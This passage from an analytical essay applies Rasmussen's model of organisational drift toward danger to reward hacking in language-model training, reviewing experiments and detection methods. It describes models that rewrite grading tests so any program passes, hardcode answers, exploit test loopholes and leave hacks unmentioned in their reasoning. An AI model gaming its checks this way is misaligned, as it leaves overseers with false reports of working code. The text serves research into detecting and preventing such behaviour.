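The cost and effort gradients remain after a safety campaign ends, so the organisation starts to migrate again. In a training run, the reward and the penalty stop together, and the parameters then stay where they are. Rasmussen did not expect the effect of any campaign to last without further effort, but the effect of a penalty on a learner does last until somebody trains the learner again.

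A new training run has a new slope, which need not include the old penalty. If the new loss decreases toward the unwanted behaviour, the learner in the quadratic example reaches the boundary in 5 units of time on average. If the new loss has no slope along x, only noise moves the learner in that direction. Starting from 5 with σ = 1, it then has about a 6 percent chance of being past the boundary after 10 units. The curvature that Springer and colleagues describe can turn the path toward directions on which safety depends, so fine-tuning on harmless material can do more damage to earlier safety training than this small chance suggests.

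Developers can keep up the counter-pressure by putting a KL penalty into fine-tuning as well. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) sets out such an objective, the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus

β Eₓ[KL(π(·|x)‖π₀(·|x))]

where x here stands for a prompt, Eₓ is the average over prompts, and π₀ is a frozen reference model.

In the earlier tutoring example, a curvature c turned progress on tutoring into harmful movement along a second direction, and the damage grew with the fourth power of the training time. Suppose the KL penalty acts like a quadratic penalty of strength β in both directions, and c is much smaller than β. The learner then stops after moving about 1/β in the tutoring direction and c/β² in the harmful direction. The damage is proportional to the square of the harmful movement, so doubling β halves the progress on tutoring but cuts the damage to about a sixteenth.

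That result depends on which prompts the penalty is averaged over. If they are all tutoring questions, a change in how the model answers dangerous requests adds nothing to the penalty. In the example, the penalty would then restrain only the tutoring direction. The harmful movement would continue at a rate of about c/β, and the damage would keep growing with the square of the training time, though more slowly than before. Developers could add dangerous requests to the prompts without writing new example answers, because the frozen model supplies the comparison.

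Another option is to keep training on some of the old material. Ackermann and colleagues mention an earlier method that added text from the original training data during reinforcement learning to keep language models from losing existing abilities. Developers could do the same with examples of refusals, but they would have to repeat them in every later run.

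## Do trained agents migrate as Rasmussen's model predicts?

According to the equations, a learner moves toward unsafe behaviour when the loss falls in that direction. Several research groups have recorded how behaviour actually changed during training, and we can compare their records with migration. Rasmussen made no predictions about learners, but four follow from his account if a learner takes the place of the workforce:

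- Unsafe behaviour grows gradually, because Rasmussen expects defences to "degenerate systematically through time".
- It grows faster under stronger pressure, because the gradients drive it.
- The learner partly uses up any added protection, because workers who get a wider margin tend to work closer to the limit.
- Nothing marks the crossing when it happens, because breaching one defence has no visible effect.

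The unsafe behaviour in these experiments is mostly reward hacking. Many of the experiments use programming tasks, where researchers can use thorough tests, kept out of training, to check whether a program that earned full reward actually works.

### Abrupt shifts between agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to study reward hacking systematically. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. Each flawed reward stood in for a true one that the agent never received. They varied how capable the agents were, mostly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

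In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the agents became larger, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so the many cars on the main road kept their speed while the stopped car's passengers remained stuck.

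These jumps are weak evidence against gradual movement, because each point on the curve is a separately trained agent, so no single agent passed through the threshold. Pan and colleagues varied training time in only one case, the Atari game, where the reward penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward at first rose along with the flawed one, then fell later in training. Migration would produce this pattern, but so would many other ways of exploiting a flawed reward.

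### How sudden is a sudden rise?

Later experiments followed single models through training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train language models on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test set with three known loopholes, and a complete test set measured true performance. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and less than 0.1 on the complete set.

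In the main experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86 percent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent. Hacking became frequent only late in training, reaching a sustained 25 percent of answers at about step 164 and 40 percent at about step 180, then levelling off near 65 percent.

A constant push toward hacking could have produced this rise, even though it looks sudden on a graph. In the earlier two-action example with the natural gradient, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a constant speed, while p stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Between steps 164 and 180, the log-odds of hacking rose by 0.69, or 0.043 per step. If they had risen at that speed from the beginning, hacks would have made up 0.03 percent of answers at step 0 and 1 percent at step 83. A researcher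 checking a few hundred answers at the start would probably have seen none. This calculation rests on two approximate points and cannot show that the push was in fact constant.

The shift to hacks also had intermediate stages. Early on, most successful programs passed both the training tests and the complete tests. Programs that passed the training tests but only some of the complete tests then became more common, and after that hacks became dominant. Counting only hacks misses part of this shift, because a program whose true score falls from 0.5 to 0.11 has become much worse but doesn't yet meet the definition of a hack.

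In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that two small language models tried to cheat early in training, mostly stopped, and then resumed. The models had permission to rewrite the code that graded their programs but were not prompted to do so. In roughly the first ten steps, they tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own program could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that any program would pass, and hacking dominated the rest of training. The same three stages appeared with five different random seeds for each model.

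Gradient descent should produce the retreat from hacking. Wu and Tang's reward gave 0.5 points for a program that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. If all the programs compile, and attempted hacks succeed with probability s and honest attempts with probability q, their average rewards are 0.5 + 3s and 0.5 + 3q. The slope leads away from hacking while s is below q, and toward it once a better version of the hack raises s above q. In Rasmussen's figure the gradients keep their direction, so we would not expect a crew to retreat without a counter-pressure. Gradual movement therefore describes parts of these runs fairly well, but the slope can reverse when the learner finds a new variant of the hack.

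### Scarce success as pressure

Falling ticket prices might put pressure on a shipping company by making it harder to earn a profit by the usual methods. Difficult problems similarly make it harder for a learner to earn reward by solving them honestly. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a reliable hack earns 3.5 points, the same as an honest solution. If a fraction q of honest attempts succeed, the hack earns an average of 3(1 − q) points more than an honest attempt. The difference is 1.2 points when 60 percent of honest attempts succeed and 2.7 points when 10 percent do.

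Wu and Tang tested the prediction about pressure in two ways. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. The other solved fewer problems and still returned to hacking. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, hacking took over earlier in both models. This second result is the clearest support for the prediction, but the limit weakened the reinforcement of honest work without changing the reward for a hack, so the experiment concerns how strongly honest work is reinforced relative to hacking.

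Raising the reward for passing may not increase pressure under GRPO, which usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is a successful hack and the other 15 earn only the 0.5 points for compiling. The hack's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether a pass is worth 3 points or 300. If seven of the other answers are honest successes, the hack's advantage falls to 1, so the push toward hacking is stronger when honest successes are scarce.

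Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected far more runs for *SimHack*, 325 in total, under 33 combinations of settings on two models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each programming task had a deliberate loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Presenting the easiest problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when honest solutions are rarer and compete less with hacks. This agrees with Wu and Tang's result.

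Other settings, such as a higher learning rate, can make hacking start earlier without adding pressure. Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers to each problem can make it start earlier. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

GRPO's division may also contribute. If a hack is very rare and all the other answers earn the same reward, the chance that a group contains one is proportional to the group's size, G. The hack's advantage is about √G, but averaging over the group divides its contribution by G. The average push toward the hack therefore grows in proportion to √G, so going from 16 answers to 64 roughly doubles it. We can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing an earlier onset with more samples.

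### Using up added protection

None of these experiments tests whether a learner uses up added protection. Beigi and colleagues came closest when they copied the model at about step 180 and continued training the copies with two of the three loopholes closed. Sixty steps later, hacks through the remaining loophole made up 61, 54 or 49 percent of answers, depending on which one was open. These were 85 to 91 percent of all hacks in each run, so total hacking was between 54 and 72 percent. With all three loopholes open, it levelled off near 65 percent, so closing two of them did little to reduce hacking.

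When the other loopholes were closed, the learner moved to the hack that still earned reward. This looks like the compensation that Rasmussen expects from workers, who take more risk because protection has made it less dangerous. But closing those loopholes did not make the open one any safer to use.

The earlier ferry simulator can show when a learner would do that. The rewards are still 1 for the usual procedure and 1.2 for a successful shortcut, but suppose the usual procedure never sinks the ferry and the shortcut sinks it one time in four. The shortcut then earns 0.9 on average, so training favours the usual procedure. If engineers fit better pumps that cut the shortcut's risk to one in ten, its average reward rises to 1.08 and training favours it instead. The better pumps have then increased the share of sailings that end in a sinking from zero to a tenth.

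If the reward ignored sinkings, the shortcut would earn 1.2 with or without the pumps. The learner would take it in both cases, and the pumps would cut sinkings from 25 to 10 percent. A learner can therefore compensate for protection in this way only if the harm affects its reward. To test the prediction, researchers would need to include the harm in the reward, train one group of agents with a safety device and another without it, and compare how often the agents take the risk and how much harm results.

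Protection can also fail without any compensation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies character training, which trains a model on a set of rules or values. It reports that character training did not prevent reward hacking during later reinforcement learning in programming environments with loopholes. The experimenters measured hacking before and after reinforcement learning, so the result gives little evidence of how hacking changed in between.

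### Does anything mark the crossing?

In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the pass rate on the training tests kept climbing after true performance had peaked near step 100, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen a successful run.

In Rasmussen's model, a skipped check on a ferry goes unnoticed because other defences hide it until there is an accident. A trained agent's reward hack goes unnoticed because the reward measures the wrong thing, and the agent can repeat the hack any number of times without causing an accident.

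Other measurements did predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues took a fixed set of known hacks and asked successive versions of the model whether each program solved its task, whether the training tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well reached 35 percent about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Among versions that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

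The researchers knew all three loopholes when they built this test. Developers can include examples only of loopholes they already know about, and they could often close those. The 35 percent mark is also a descriptive choice, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

Reading the model's written reasoning would have helped too, but only partly. In about 33 percent of the cases where the model could identify how a hack worked when asked directly, its reasoning during training did not mention this. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82 percent of known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the program was wrong.

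Wu and Tang looked at internal activity instead. They used pairs of ordinary sentences, unrelated to programming, to find a pattern associated with taking illegitimate shortcuts. A randomly chosen hack scored higher on this pattern than a randomly chosen other answer 97 percent of the time, so the crossing was detectable in internal activity. However, the pattern grew stronger as hacking increased, rather than well before it.

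The detectors in the 2022 study were less reliable. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's actions with those of an agent they trusted. On the same measure, where guessing scores 50 percent, a detector based on the average difference scored 89 percent on one traffic task but 45 percent on the epidemic task. A detector based on the range of differences scored 88 percent on the epidemic task but 57 percent on another traffic task. These figures come from only 10 to 23 agents per task. Together, the experiments support the prediction for anyone who watches the reward, but they don't support the stronger claim that the crossing is undetectable.

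### Discovery and spread

These curves have two plausible explanations besides migration. The learner may find a shortcut by chance, which training then quickly reinforces, or hacking learned on one task may generalise to others.

Runs in which hacking never appears support the discovery explanation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such runs, one in which the flawed reward favoured a certain tone in answers to general instructions and one in which it favoured a certain format in answers to medical questions. The experimenters think hacking did not appear because these features were rare and therefore hard to discover, and they expect that it would take much longer training to emerge. This remains a conjecture because they did not run the longer training.

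Deng and colleagues found that a model which hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset of hacking sooner. In one of their environments, wrong programs without hardcoded answers were fairly common among those that passed the visible examples. Programs with the example answers hardcoded were much rarer, but eventually dominated. Gradual migration through slightly worse programs would not obviously lead to hardcoding.

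There is also good evidence that hacking generalises. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on one task with a loophole and measured hacking on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. One model's hacking rate rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent after it. Another's was 3 percent after it had learned from example answers and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

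The spread may go beyond programming. Beigi and colleagues also asked each saved version of their model questions unrelated to code. The score from their direct questions about hacks accounted for 77 percent of the variation in how often the answers were misaligned, or showed harmful or unwanted attitudes. The score rose about 45 training steps before the rate of misaligned answers did, but because both rose during training, the correlation alone does not establish a cause. Rasmussen's model gives no reason to expect that a crew that skips a check on the bow doors will start to behave badly in unrelated matters.

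Each explanation predicts something different about runs that researchers could carry out:

| Observation | Migration | Discovery, then reinforcement | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of hacking before the visible rise | Climb steadily | Flat until the first success | Rise when hacks on related tasks earn reward |
| Starting with a few working hacks | Gives a small head start | Removes most of the wait | Also brings forward hacks on related tasks |
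| Tasks on which hacking never earns reward | No growth | No growth | Growth |

Repeating the same run does little to distinguish random discovery from Brownian noise around a steady push, because both would make the onset vary between runs. Deng and colleagues compared two sets of five runs with identical settings, and the typical onset differed by about 24 percent on average.

One experiment by Beigi and colleagues comes close to starting with a few working hacks. They switched their hacking model's reward to the complete tests, and its hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward. Hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level the first time had taken 164. They note that the model could still explain the hacks throughout, which is consistent with it having retained the ability to hack.

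The remaining 3 percent may be enough to explain the faster return. In the two-action example with a plain gradient, climbing to 25 percent from 3 percent takes about a seventh as long as from 0.4 percent. If the original model hacked about 0.4 percent of the time, the higher starting rate would by itself account for the difference. The experiment therefore fits discovery well but does not rule out a steady push. It is also consistent with Rasmussen's warning that a counter-pressure works only while it lasts.

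A real training run could involve all three processes. A learner might find a hack by chance, follow a steady gradient toward using it more, and then carry it over to other tasks, but only the second stage resembles migration.

Reward hacking could also increase as developers train new versions of a model. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, found that rates fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. It could not rule out that the models now hack on harder tasks instead.

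### Tracking movement in shares

The hacking curve looks different in the log-odds calculated earlier than it does in percentages. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, February 2026) makes a general proposal along these lines for software companies. It suggests tracking an operating point through quantities expressed as shares, such as how engineers divide their week between new features, reliability work and routine operations.

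Shares always add up to 1, so one of them cannot rise unless another falls. This makes ordinary distance misleading. In Krasnovsky's example, a company considers itself unsafe if feature work exceeds reliability work by more than 50 percent. The table gives his approximate shares, with both distances calculated from them:

| Week | Features | Reliability | Operations | Features ÷ reliability | Ordinary distance from start | Log-ratio distance from start |
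|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Less routine work | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Less reliability work | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.96 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

An alarm set at an ordinary distance of 0.2 would go off for the harmless change and miss the dangerous one. Log-ratio distance has the same problem, because the harmless change is still larger. Only the ratio of features to reliability shows the danger. Krasnovsky proposes reporting such ratios separately, but he also wants to use the overall distance as a warning level, which would be misleading in this example.

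He describes each step of movement in log-ratio coordinates z as

z ← z + βu + ε

where u is the pressure, β is the size of the step and ε is noise. An observer can estimate only the product βu. A record of movement therefore cannot distinguish strong pressure on a system that responds slowly from weak pressure on one that responds quickly, which makes it hard to test the prediction about pressure without changing the pressure deliberately, as Wu and Tang did.

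This proposal includes no experiment, unlike Krasnovsky's tests on software components, described earlier. He lists hypotheses for others to test, such as that the distance from a safe reference will rise before a system crosses a limit. The limits are mostly administrative, as in those tests, so the method would not find an unknown safety boundary. He wrote the proposal for software operations and does not apply it to a learner.

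Deng and colleagues use the same kind of coordinates for a learner, without citing Rasmussen. For each training problem, their simulator tracks the logarithms of two ratios: correct answers to failures other than hacks, and hacks to those same failures. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted when hacking would begin in the larger one under eight combinations of settings. The average error in the typical onset was 11.3 percent, about half the error from using five real runs. For one combination the error was zero, most likely because those runs never reached onset and the evaluation counted the final step as their onset. Without that combination, the average would be 12.9 percent.

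They also used the simulator to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, onset came almost twice as late with these orders as with four standard ones. This is a practical reason to track log-ratios, whether or not the movement is migration.

Log-ratios make early growth easier to see. An increase in hacking from 0.01 to 0.1 percent counts as much as one from 10 to about 53 percent. But calculating them requires accurate estimates of very small shares. A researcher who finds no hacks in 256 answers can conclude only that the true share is probably below about 1.2 percent. At the speed estimated from Beigi and colleagues' run, hacking would grow from 1 to 25 percent in about 80 steps, or sooner if the learner discovered a more effective hack.
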